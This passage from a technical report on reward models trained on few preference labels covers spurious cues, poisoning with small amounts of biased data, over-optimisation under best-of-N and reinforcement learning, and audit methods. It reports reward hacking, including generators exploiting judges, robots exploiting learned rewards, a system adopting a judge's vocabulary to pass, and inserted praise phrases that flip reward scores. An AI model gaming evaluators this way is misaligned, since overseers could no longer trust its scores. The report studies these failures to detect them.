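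Length and complexity influenced the models' predictions more on held-out pairs than on training pairs. The models predicted unseen pairs well when people preferred the longer answer, but had to memorise the cases in which people preferred the shorter one. When this happens, high accuracy on the training pairs hides a length shortcut that still affects every new output.

All these results are associations, and the estimate of G for each pair comes from only five runs. A smaller replication with a three-billion-parameter model gave similar results on PRISM.

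Each run used roughly 46,000 or 110,000 training pairs, at least 150 times as many as the editor's 300, so the sizes of these effects don't carry over. The incentive to widen leads on easy pairs still applies because it comes from the logistic loss, although a strong penalty limits it. A strongly penalised linear head can also memorise few exceptions, so it would probably leave many of them in the wrong order. The result about writers matters if the editor's summaries come from several generators. The recruitment result matters less because there is only one editor.

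### What under 1% of biased data can do

Reward models can learn some cues from only a few hundred examples, even in a large dataset. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started from 71,600 pairs and deleted those with bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred one used bold text or a list. They trained reward models with eight billion parameters on this data and tested each format on 200 pairs that differed only in that format. Choosing the formatted answer 50% of the time would mean no preference.

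| Share of biased pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Depending on how many pairs remained after the deletions, 0.7% was roughly 200 to 500 pairs, about the size of the editor's whole dataset. In a set of 300, 0.7% is two pairs and 0.14% is less than one. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that two odd labels would spoil the editor's reward model. It does show how much a model can learn from a few hundred consistent examples when no others contradict them, because the deletions had also removed every counterexample.

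The ridge formula gives a rough estimate of the effect two pairs could have. Suppose the summaries in each pair differ only in bold text, no other pair varies in that direction, and the squared length of each difference is 1. With a total penalty of 300, the fit gives the bold version 2/302, or 0.7%, of the lead set by the labels. That lead would rarely decide between summaries with different content. But the bold version would win every comparison in which nothing else differed, because a win rate counts which score is higher, regardless of the margin. For the same reason, the 88% in the table doesn't show how much quality bold text could outweigh.

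Real embeddings are messier, and the other 298 pairs could easily cancel an effect this small or add to it. Even if the editor ignores bold text, the choices in these two pairs will both favor bold text or both favor plain text half the time.

### Freezing or tuning the network

None of these studies compares a frozen embedding, low-rank tuning and full training on a few hundred judgments from one person. The closest evidence favours small changes to the encoder. Blair and colleagues tuned an encoder with LoRA on 750 artificial examples and varied the rank, which controls how many parameters the method adds. Accuracy on real ratings rose from 67.6% at rank 4 to 68.7% at rank 16, then fell to 63.8% at rank 64, below the 65.2% of the untuned encoder. They ran each setting only once, but the drop at rank 64 is large. They think the extra parameters had begun to overwrite useful structure from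 pretraining.

Full training adjusts far more parameters. Verhoeven and colleagues review earlier work on language models and report that low-rank tuning memorises less than full fine-tuning at the same level of performance. This suggests that full training is the riskiest choice for a small dataset, although the earlier work did not study reward models.

The advantage can reverse with more data. When Li and colleagues used 15,000 curated preference pairs, training the whole network gave a score 11 points higher than training only a linear head. Full training can in principle build features that a frozen embedding lacks. But 300 labels contain little information about how to check facts, and strengthening an existing style feature is an easier way to reduce the loss.

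A frozen embedding with a linear head is therefore a sensible default for the editor's project. The developer still has to choose which layer to take the embedding from. In Li and colleagues' tests, the best layer was always between 4 and 12 layers below the top, and in one model it scored 5.8 points higher than the last layer. The editor's 60 test pairs have a margin of error of about 11 points, so they cannot reliably identify the best layer. It is better to choose the layer on a large public dataset for a similar task and save the editor's test pairs for testing the finished reward model.

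## What happens when a generator is optimised against the shortcut

Held-out accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks pairs like the ones the editor judged. But selection and training favour the highest-scoring outputs, which may be rare or absent in the labelled pairs. So a reward model can rank nearly every test pair correctly and still give its highest score to the worst output.

### Rare outputs and average accuracy

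*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives an example with three possible outputs, in which the learned reward is 60% true value and 40% spurious score.

| Output | Share of the generator's outputs | True value | Spurious score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Among random pairs of different outputs, 92% compare A with B, and the reward orders these correctly. It gets every pair with C wrong, so its accuracy is 92%. Under best-of-N selection, mean true value rises from 0.74 for a single output to 0.84 with four candidates, because the reward ranks A above B. It then falls with more candidates, because C is selected whenever it appears. With 19 candidates, selection is slightly worse than picking at random, and with 100 the mean is 0.47.

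In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) work out how bad this can get. They measure a reward model's error by ε², the average squared difference between learned and true reward over the generator's ordinary outputs. An output with probability 1/N has little effect on this average, so its own error can be as large as ε√N. Yet N draws include it about 63% of the time. If rewards run from 0 to 1, ε² is only 0.01 and N is 100, a worthless output that the generator produces 1% of the time could get a perfect score. On average, about one of the editor's 60 test pairs would contain such an output, and there is a 30% chance that none would.

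Their main result concerns regret, the shortfall in true value compared with some better generator. For rewards between 0 and 1 and large enough N, and leaving out constants, the regret of best-of-N is at most

C × ln(1/ε)/N + ε√N.

Here C measures how rarely the original generator produces the better generator's outputs. Adding candidates reduces the first term because they are more likely to include a good output, but increases the second because they are also more likely to include a badly misjudged one. Huang and colleagues prove that this increase does occur in the worst case. Even with the ideal N, the worst-case regret of best-of-N shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while that of the best possible method shrinks in proportion to ε. They describe a method that achieves this faster rate by making rare outputs with high scores less likely to be chosen, but its ideal setting depends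 on C and ε, which a developer seldom knows.

These bounds concern average true value. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) shows that, under mild conditions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for a developer who cares only how often the selected output beats an ordinary one. If N is chosen badly, best-of-N is still open to the same exploitation.

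### A shortcut that wastes selection and one that does harm

A shortcut can promote ordinary outputs as well as bad ones like output C. Let q be the quality of a summary and s its number of quotations, both scaled to follow independent standard normal distributions. The learned reward is r = q + s. If quotations make no difference to value, so that V = q, then quality and quotations contribute equally to the score of the summary with the highest reward. That summary's average quality is 1/√2, or 71%, of what selection by quality alone would achieve. Quality still rises with every extra candidate, so the shortcut does no harm, but matching a perfect choice among 100 summaries takes about 3,000 candidates.

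Now suppose that a summary loses value when its number of quotations is far from the usual one, so that

V = q − 0.3s².

Small departures from the usual number cost little, and the labelled pairs contain few large ones. Strictly speaking, quotations now affect value, and the reward model's mistake is to use them in the wrong form. For a given score r, both q and s have mean r/2 and variance 1/2, so

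E[V | r] = r/2 − 0.3(r²/4 + 1/2) = −0.15 + 0.5r − 0.075r².

Average value therefore rises with the learned reward up to r = 3.3 and falls after that.

| Candidates, N | Mean learned reward of the winner | Mean true value | Mean true value if q alone decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.53 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 0.65 | 2.21 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 0.55 | 2.94 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 0.33 | 3.55 |

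A developer who watches only the learned reward would see steady progress in every row of the table, although true value peaks at about 80 candidates. Held-out accuracy would not reveal the decline either, because it doesn't show where the errors are. This reward orders 75% of random pairs correctly by true value, the same figure as in the editor's test.

The peak is very sensitive to the weight on the shortcut. If the head gave quotations half as much weight, the peak would move from about 80 candidates to about ten trillion. A developer who can't remove a shortcut may still gain a lot by weakening it, at least when the features follow a bell curve.

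But if the cue has heavier tails, so that a few outputs have an enormous value of it, those outputs get almost all of the highest scores, and the winner's quality is no better than average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning with a penalty on distance from the original generator. If the error in the reward has heavy tails, a generator can reach an arbitrarily high reward with no more true value than it started with. If the error has light tails and is independent of true value, loosening the penalty raises true value without limit. The reward models measured in the paper were consistent with light tails. That is mildly reassuring, but the light-tail result also requires independence, which is a strong assumption and fails in the example with 0.3s².

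Selection can also fail from the start. In an earlier example, a reward head ordered only 31% of pairs correctly once the link between cue and quality had reversed. Given two candidates from that population, it would usually keep the worse one. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four ways true value can change under best-of-N as N grows: it rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls throughout. Their claim that these are the only possibilities for any bounded true reward is too strong. If average value rises, falls and rises again as the learned reward increases, true value under best-of-N can do the same as N grows. One such case is an average value of 1.08u − 1.92u² + u³, where u is the output's rank by learned reward, scaled from 0 to 1. The claim does hold when average value changes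 direction only once, as it does in the quotation example.

### Reward misidentification in simulated robots

Tien and colleagues made the first systematic study of this problem in 2022. They used simulated robot tasks because each came with a written reward formula, which they could use to produce error-free labels and later to measure true performance. In Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

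The researchers generated varied behaviour by replacing some or all of an expert controller's actions with random ones. They then compared every pair among 40, 120 or 324 recorded runs, giving 780, 7,140 or 52,326 pairs. The smallest set therefore has the same number of pairs and independent items as a full ranking of 40 summaries. After training a small neural network to learn the reward, they used reinforcement learning to train a new controller on that reward for a million steps. They measured test accuracy on the 1,770 pairs among 60 separate runs and averaged success rates over three random seeds.

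| Task | Training pairs | Test accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 0.939 | 0.040 | 0.827 |
| | 7,140 | 0.962 | 0.053 | |
| | 52,326 | 0.966 | 0.100 | |
| Feeding | 780 | 0.891 | 0.057 | 0.990 |
| | 7,140 | 0.960 | 0.437 | |
| | 52,326 | 0.976 | 0.603 | |
| Itch Scratching | 780 | 0.869 | 0.000 | 0.970 |
| | 7,140 | 0.918 | 0.003 | |
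| | 52,326 | 0.928 | 0.013 | |

More pairs raised accuracy in every task, but only Feeding improved much. Poor training of the controller could also explain the failures, so Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score each failing controller against one trained on the true reward. The failing controller scored higher in all nine cases, so the learned reward was at fault. They call this reward misidentification, and they saw it again in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, where test accuracy was 92% to 94% but the landings were disastrous.

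For HalfCheetah, a running robot, however, more data corrected the learned reward. With 780 pairs, the learned reward was again higher for the worse controller. With 7,140 it was about equal for the two, and with 52,326 it was clearly higher for the better one. Success was still only 33% with the largest set, but that was a failure of reinforcement learning. Tien and colleagues think HalfCheetah was easier because its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received directly as an input.

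The failures resemble the quotation example. In Feeding, where the reward model had learned the signed distance between spoon and mouth, the trained policy moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. In Reacher, fast joint movement had a slight positive correlation with true reward in the training runs. The reward model gave speed only a small weight, but the arm could spin far faster than in any labelled run, so spinning produced more reward than reaching the target.

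Tien and colleagues then looked for what made misidentification worse.

- **Irrelevant inputs.** In Reacher, the true reward ignores joint angles and speeds. Removing such inputs improved performance greatly, and performance fell almost in a straight line as the researchers put more of them back. Removal did not help in Feeding, where the problem was a relevant input in the wrong form.
- **Missing inputs.** In a separate Feeding experiment, success fell from 97% to 4% when the reward model could not observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the contents. A controller trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the information mattered for learning the reward rather than for doing the task.
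- **Complex features.** In Itch Scratching, more data and larger networks did not help. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched successfully.
- **Label noise.** A simulated evaluator who followed the Bradley-Terry formula mislabelled under 3% of pairs. Test accuracy was as high as with perfect labels, or higher, but the resulting controllers were much worse.
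- **Network size.** Larger reward models did worse on 780 pairs, and held-out accuracy mostly reflected this. With 52,326 pairs, only Feeding improved steadily as the network grew. In one comparison, the larger network was closer to the true reward on the labelled kind of behaviour but further from it on the behaviour that reinforcement learning produced.

Two remedies also failed. The researchers penalised behaviour that a separate network classified as unlike the training runs, but the robots learned to exploit this penalty and performance got worse. After 50 rounds of collecting new labels on the robots' latest behaviour, test error was very low but performance was poor.

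These reward models started with random weights and took at most a few dozen numbers as input, so their success rates are weak evidence about a head on a pretrained embedding. The missing-input result is more relevant, because the editor's reward head would also lack information it needs if its embedding represents factual accuracy poorly.

One good run is also weak evidence that a reward is safe. In one of Chen and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent carries a glass of water whose ripples settle when the agent stands still. In runs where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success. Results varied a lot between five random seeds, mainly because the learned reward favoured the spurious goal of calm water in some seeds but not in others.

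### Over-optimisation curves and the number of labels

Measuring true value at every stage of optimisation would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with six billion parameters as the evaluator. They used it to label up to 100,000 pairs for training smaller reward models, and treated its "gold" score as the true value.

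They measured how far optimisation had moved the generator by its KL divergence from the original. This is the average, over the new generator's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become. For best-of-N it is ln N − (N−1)/N. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they found that the gain in gold score followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-N,
- d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

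The coefficient a sets the initial gain and b the later decline. The best-of-N formula was chosen using data up to N = 1,000 and correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so they withstood more optimisation.

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Random noise in the reward reduces the gain from selection but never reverses it if the noise is independent and well behaved, as when V = q above. They attribute the decline mostly to outputs outside the range of the training data. Their example is a reward model that learns that longer answers are better, which stops being true beyond some length.

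Their reward models, whatever their size, did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and gold scores after optimisation were correspondingly poor. Four passes over the same data were no better than one, while four times as much data helped substantially. The threshold of 2,000 seems specific to their setup, however, and need not rule out smaller projects. They trained entire GPT-3 models from 2020 on a very broad range of requests, whereas Sun and colleagues showed that reward heads on newer embeddings can learn useful preferences from 500 pairs.

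A newer study, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models on as few as 600 comparisons and as many as 300,000. For each reward model, it increased N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gain in gold score. This peak gain grew linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, though ln M did almost as well at 99.0%. Under either fit, the benefit of adding comparisons diminishes quickly.

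Their theory explains why. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and if outputs have unrelated values, the labels say nothing about any others. The best a developer can do is pick the best of those 2M, or of the fraction p that suits the current request. If values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected gain is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence. With p = 1, going from 300 labels to 30,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about a third.

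Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in proportion to ln(pM). Taken literally with p = 1, 300 labels would support a K of 5.7, or best-of-N with about 800 candidates. This is a poor guide for the editor's project because the theory treats outputs as unrelated, so it contains no features and therefore no shortcuts. In the quotation example, true value starts to fall at about 80 candidates. The experiments also used the gold score to find each peak, and the editor's project has no such score.

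### Selection and reinforcement learning as sources of pressure

Best-of-N can only return something the generator already produces, and its KL divergence is never more than ln N. Reinforcement learning can move the generator much further. In the quotation example, the difference is easy to calculate. With the penalty of strength β from the first section, the ideal solution multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). Both q and s then have mean 1/β and keep a variance of 1, so

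E[V] = 1/β − 0.3(1/β² + 1).

| Penalty strength, β | Mean of q, and of s | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | −0.30 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | −20.3 |

Halving the penalty from its best value removes the entire gain, and at β = 0.1 the result is far worse than anything in the best-of-N table. Best-of-N would need more than 10^44 candidates to increase the number of quotations as much. Real training usually stops well short of the ideal solution, and a summary can hold only a limited number of quotations, but a weak penalty is still clearly riskier than a large N.

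Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so the two methods are hard to compare on that scale. At equal learned reward, the two methods had similar gold scores, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

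Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs a generator is likely to produce, even if it ranks them all correctly. The minimum time for a given improvement scales as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance a thousandfold makes it ten times longer. A less accurate reward model with larger gaps can therefore raise true value faster. The gaps also depend on the generator. If its summaries are all about equally accurate but vary in their use of quotations, most of the training signal will come from the quotations.

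*RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, reports that accuracy on the benchmark strongly predicted best-of-N results across 113 reward models. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the generator and the reward model came from the same model family.

Developers can also optimise a generator without training or large-scale selection, by revising its instructions until its scores improve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that explained the defects it found. After one change to its prompt, an automatic judge accepted 80.0% of its explanations, up from 23.1%, because the system had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system was no more precise at identifying defects. Such a prompt is easy to read and reverse, but it affects every output until someone notices the problem.

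Stopping early limits the damage from any of these methods. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats rewards as vectors and shows how to choose a safe stopping point from an upper limit on the angle between the learned reward and the true one. The rule stops optimisation before any true reward within that angle could start to decrease, so it usually gives up some real improvement. With 300 labels, a developer could justify only a wide angle, so the rule would stop very early.

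### Recent evidence from language models

Over-optimisation also occurs when developers train a generator directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that win rates judged by GPT-4 followed the same formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on length. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

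*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether more accurate judges train better story writers. The judges were language models that picked the better of two stories. A larger model, trained on votes for stories on Reddit, labelled the training data and served as the gold evaluator. The researchers saved one judge at several points in its training and used the saved versions to train story generators. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better generator than the later version with 82.3%.

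They also compared judges that wrote out their reasoning with judges that answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but generators trained against the immediate judges reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight settings. The two types of judge were also trained differently, so the result doesn't show that reasoning was the cause. With reasoning judges, the largest generator's rating peaked after about 130 training steps and then declined, while the two smallest were still near their peaks when the run ended at about 460 steps. A more capable generator may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but the researchers did not test this.

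The gold evaluator also had weaknesses. In one setting with a judge that answered immediately, 94% of the generator's stories began with the same line at the point where it was rated highest. A different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two types of generator and preferred the story from the generator trained by an immediate-answer judge in only 42 pairs, which is no clear advantage.

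## Finding candidate cues in the labels and the fitted reward

A developer who suspects that a reward head favours quotations can easily design a direct test. More often, nobody knows which of thousands of properties to suspect, and held-out accuracy doesn't identify them. Several checks can narrow the search without more labels from the editor. Most of these checks only find properties that predict the labels or the scores, and the editor may actually value some of those properties.

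### Refitting on shuffled labels

One quick check is to randomize the labels and train again. For each of the 300 pairs, the developer tosses a coin and swaps the winner and loser if it lands heads, then repeats the whole training procedure, including the choice of penalty and layer, and records the accuracy. A few hundred repetitions show what accuracy the procedure reaches when there is nothing to learn. The swap has to be made pair by pair because many datasets store the winner first, which makes every label the same, and shuffling identical labels changes nothing.

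With a weak penalty, accuracy on the shuffled training pairs will be close to 100%, because the head can fit random labels. Cross-validation gives a more useful comparison. The developer divides the pairs into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and rotates until every pair has a prediction from a head that wasn't trained on it. On shuffled labels this accuracy should average 50%, and about 95% of the repetitions should fall between roughly 44% and 56%. If the average is well above 50%, the procedure has a leak, such as choosing the penalty by its accuracy on the same test pairs.

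The shuffle should match how the editor produced the labels. If the editor ranked 40 summaries, the developer should shuffle the ranking rather than the 780 pairwise comparisons it implies, because randomizing each comparison independently would understate the correlations that arise by chance.

A result of 75% on the real labels is far outside the shuffled range, so the embedding contains something that predicts the editor's choices. But a head that relied entirely on quotations would also pass this test, because a systematic cue, like a causal feature, predicts the real labels and fails on the shuffled ones.

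### Predicting the labels from surface properties

The developer can next train a second, much smaller reward model that receives only properties that do not by themselves make a summary good, such as word count, formatting, the generator that wrote the summary, its date, and whether the editor saw it first or second. This model uses the same logistic regression and the same ten parts as the full one. If it does nearly as well, the labels are largely predictable without reading the text.

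Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, report many baselines of this kind. Their dataset contains 2.8 million texts and real decisions about them, such as upvotes, prizes and editors' choices. They measure prediction by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random successful text above a random unsuccessful one, so guessing would give 0.5.

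One task was to predict whether news outlets would cover a company's press release. Using only the company's coverage rate on its other releases gave an AUC of 0.673, about the same as a model based on all the words in the release (0.675). After cleaning the data, the researchers tested the word model on companies that were not in its training data, and its AUC fell from 0.640 to 0.584. Balancing the topics lowered it to 0.546. Two thirds of the model's improvement over chance on the cleaned data had therefore come from recognising companies and topics.

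Collection methods can also create a cue. For an early part of a task about the BBC's most-read articles, one archived page showed full headlines of about 50 characters and another showed them cut to about 35. Headline length then correlated at 0.65 with the label, although readers' choices didn't cause the correlation. The editor's data could have a similar fault if two generators' summaries passed through different software before the editor saw them.

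For the editor's 300 pairs, suppose that the full model orders 225 correctly and the surface model 210.

| | Surface model right | Surface model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model right | 187 | 38 | 225 |
| Full model wrong | 23 | 52 | 75 |
| Total | 210 | 90 | 300 |

The full model leads by five points, but the margin of error is also about five points, so 300 labels are barely enough to show that the embedding adds anything. Of the 90 pairs that the surface model gets wrong, the full model orders only 42% correctly, which suggests that it often follows the same surface properties. Labelling mistakes could also explain this, since both models would seem wrong on a mislabelled pair. The 95% interval for the 42% runs from 33% to 53%, so the full model may be no worse than guessing on such pairs.

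Another approach is to subtract from each score what a regression predicts from the surface properties, then measure the accuracy that remains. When Spangher and colleagues did this for joke upvotes with 58 properties of surface and context, the AUC fell from 0.747 to 0.641. For finalists in a caption contest, it fell from 0.612 to 0.521, close to guessing. The adjusted figures are lower limits, because the subtraction also removes real quality that varies with a property such as length.

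Subtraction also adds noise. When the researchers shuffled the properties among the texts, subtracting them still reproduced 42% to 73% of the original drop on three of thirteen tasks. The noise would be worse with 300 pairs, where 58 irrelevant properties would explain about 19% of the variation in scores by chance. A list of five or ten properties would add less noise, but the surface model cannot detect a cue missing from its list.

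### Comparing reward heads trained on different samples

A third check uses disagreement between reward heads. The developer draws 300 pairs with replacement from the editor's 300, so some appear more than once and about 37% do not appear at all, then trains a head on the sample. Repeating this produces an ensemble of heads. If the heads give very different scores to the same summary, the labels do not determine how the reward should score it. Reading the summaries with the most disagreement may reveal a property they share.

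The developer should measure agreement between the reward model's heads on the generator's outputs, especially those that best-of-N selection would choose. Training makes the heads rank the labelled pairs similarly, so their agreement on those pairs is uninformative. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models with similar performance on familiar data could give very different rewards once developers used them to steer a generator.

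Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show what disagreement leaves out. They divide each head's error into a part c that all the heads share and a part u of its own. If these parts are independent and there are J heads, then

error variance of the average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Disagreement here is the variance of the heads' scores for one output. The shared error c does not affect it, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Afrin and Shihab also give an upper limit on the average amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true quality in best-of-N selection. For normally distributed errors with variance v and no constant offset, the limit is √(2v ln N). The table compares two ensembles of ten heads.

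| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement | Error variance of the average | Limit on overstatement, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that share a shortcut | 1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 1.02 | 2.4 |
| Heads with separate errors | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.7 |

The first ensemble looks five times more consistent, but its average score has ten times the error variance. Further analysis of the scores cannot reveal the error that all the heads share. If every head wrongly adds a point for quotations, the scores are the same as they would be if quotations really were worth a point. Detecting shared error therefore requires an outside judgment of quality. A stronger language model is a doubtful substitute for the editor, because its own errors would look exactly like errors shared by all the heads.

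Heads trained on resampled labels are likely to share a spurious cue, so comparing them can fail to reveal it. If quotations agree with 285 of the 300 labels, most resampled sets will contain between 8 and 22 counterexamples, so every head will learn to favour quotations. The strongest cue that matches the labels only by chance can also survive resampling. If it agrees with 61% of the labels, it will agree with more than 55% in nearly every resampled set, because all the sets come from the same 300 pairs.

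Chance cues are easier to see if the developer splits the articles into two halves and trains a head on each. A cue that predicts the labels by chance in one half would predict them in the other only by a second coincidence. Each head trains on only 150 pairs, so the developer should average over many random splits.

Comparing heads built on different base models can reveal another kind of error. In the caption experiment from the section on embeddings, heads built on two sizes of the same base model had opposite preferences about length. This comparison needs no extra labels, but all the heads learn from the same editor's judgments of the same pairs. In *Helping or Herding?*, ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but some faults remained because every member made similar errors.

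A newer experiment had the same outcome. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a generator on school mathematics problems, using several language models to judge its solutions. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the combined reward kept rising. The generator had found patterns of reasoning that most of the judges approved, even though the solutions were wrong. Agreement is therefore poor evidence that a score is right, though high disagreement is still a good reason to inspect an output.

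### Searching for cues automatically

A developer can list only the surface properties that come to mind. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) instead gives a language model batches of examples without labels and has it propose surface patterns, each with a line of code that checks whether a text has the pattern. A second language model checks the code, and the researchers merge near-duplicate patterns. They then use 70% of the examples to test whether each pattern predicts a label, and retest the patterns that do on the other 30%.

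The first test used data where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The 625 proposals contained 172 distinct patterns, and the statistical tests and a ranking selected ten of them. These included word overlap and negation, two cues that researchers had already found in this dataset by other means. Proposing and checking the patterns cost about $2.40 in language model fees.

Ravuru and Srivastava then applied the method to RewardBench 2, the reward model benchmark mentioned in the previous section. The last column below follows from their odds ratios.

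| Subset | Patterns that passed | Example of a pattern | Outcome when present | Same outcome when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | Over 300 words | 82% rejected | 42% |
| Safety | 61 | Apologetic words | 89% chosen | 24% |
| Math | 4 | "let me help you solve this step by step" | 86% chosen | 21% |
| Factuality | 3 | Section headings | 47% chosen | 24% |
| Ties | 195 | Much longer than the prompt | 84% rejected | 72% |
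| Precise instruction following | 0 | None | | |

Some of these patterns are probably not shortcuts. In the safety subset, the better response is often a refusal, and refusals tend to contain an apology. Removing "sorry" would leave such a response just as good, but the refusal itself matters. The researchers attribute another pattern that passed, the name of a Harry Potter house in the Ties subset, to noise about one topic. A random split does not reliably remove such noise, because responses to the same question can fall on both sides.

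In the last subset, all 95 candidates failed. Ravuru and Srivastava say that discovery alone cannot show whether the labels have no surface cues or have cues that the code could not express. The second explanation seems plausible, because one request may call for a bulleted list and another may forbid it. The subset may also have been too small to reveal a weak cue. Finding no cues therefore does not prove that a dataset is free of them.

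The benchmark results also describe only the labels, since Ravuru and Srivastava did not test a reward model on the benchmarks. Their results on film reviews show why this matters. Words such as "excellent" strongly predicted the label, but removing any of the 13 patterns they could test hardly changed the classifier's predictions.

Other methods describe in ordinary language what predicts preferences. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns a set of preferences into written principles that people can inspect for bias. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from a reward model's scores instead of human labels. From 50 scored pairs of responses, it listed six suspected shortcuts, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Fifty pairs is a small sample, but scoring them requires no human judgments, so a developer could easily score thousands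 more.

### Reading the features inside the embedding

Code can count quotations but cannot easily recognise a confident tone. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features, may capture properties like tone. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) train a linear reward head on these features, so each score is a weighted sum of feature strengths. A language model reads the texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common.

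Two features that correlated with human preference were described as "calculations and programming" and "ethical considerations". These descriptions are too broad to show whether the reward favours correct calculations or text that merely looks mathematical. The head was also trained on about 80,000 preferences, and the autoencoder had 16 times as many features as the embedding had numbers. At the same ratio, the editor's embedding would produce 65,536 candidate features for 300 labels.

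A developer can avoid fitting so many weights by analysing the existing head. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) split a linear head's score into one contribution per feature. A feature with direction d_i in the embedding has weight w·d_i in the score. They then look for features that contribute unusually much to the scores of known reward hacks, which are outputs that score highly by exploiting errors in the reward. A new project has no such examples, but its developer could compare the summaries that best-of-N selects with ordinary ones. Features that contribute much more to the selected summaries' scores are good candidates for inspection, although some will reflect real quality.

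*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for scores that change when they should not. The researchers paraphrased responses, or added phrases such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users", until the reward model reversed its preference between two responses. They call a feature unstable if these edits change, on average, the difference in that feature between the two responses. A small network trained on the differences between responses could detect the reversed pairs, and did so much better with sparse features than with the original embedding. This method needs edits that already reverse the reward model's preference, and it would probably miss a preference for long summaries if the paraphrases kept the same length.

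Sparse features are not always the best way to find what predicts a label. Spangher and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs, which selects 20 sparse features and has a language model name them, with ExperiGen, in which a language model proposes criteria over four rounds and tests each one on 300 examples. The published HypotheSAEs software had a lower AUC than ExperiGen on all fourteen tasks, and its AUC was below 0.5 on four of them. ExperiGen had the advantage of using about 120 criteria per task, compared with 20 features for HypotheSAEs. The comparison measured only prediction, so it does not show which method finds more spurious cues.

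### An audit with planted cues

Tests for unknown cues are hard to evaluate because nobody has a full list of the cues in a real dataset. Spangher and colleagues therefore planted a cue of their own. They added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones, so that the mark alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.70. They then wrote one criterion that described the mark literally and another that disguised it as a matter of craft, "typographic closure after the punchline". A language model scored the jokes on these two criteria and on two real ones.

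The audit included three measurements that a developer could adapt to a reward head:

- Word scrambling puts the words of each text in random order and scores it again. If the scores still predict the label, they depend on things like length or vocabulary, not on the argument or the timing of a joke.
- Surface variance explained is the share of the variation in scores that a regression can predict from length and formatting.
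- Stratified AUC compares the AUC over all texts with the AUC among texts that have the same level of a suspect property. If it falls to 0.5 within these groups, or strata, the property accounted for the prediction.

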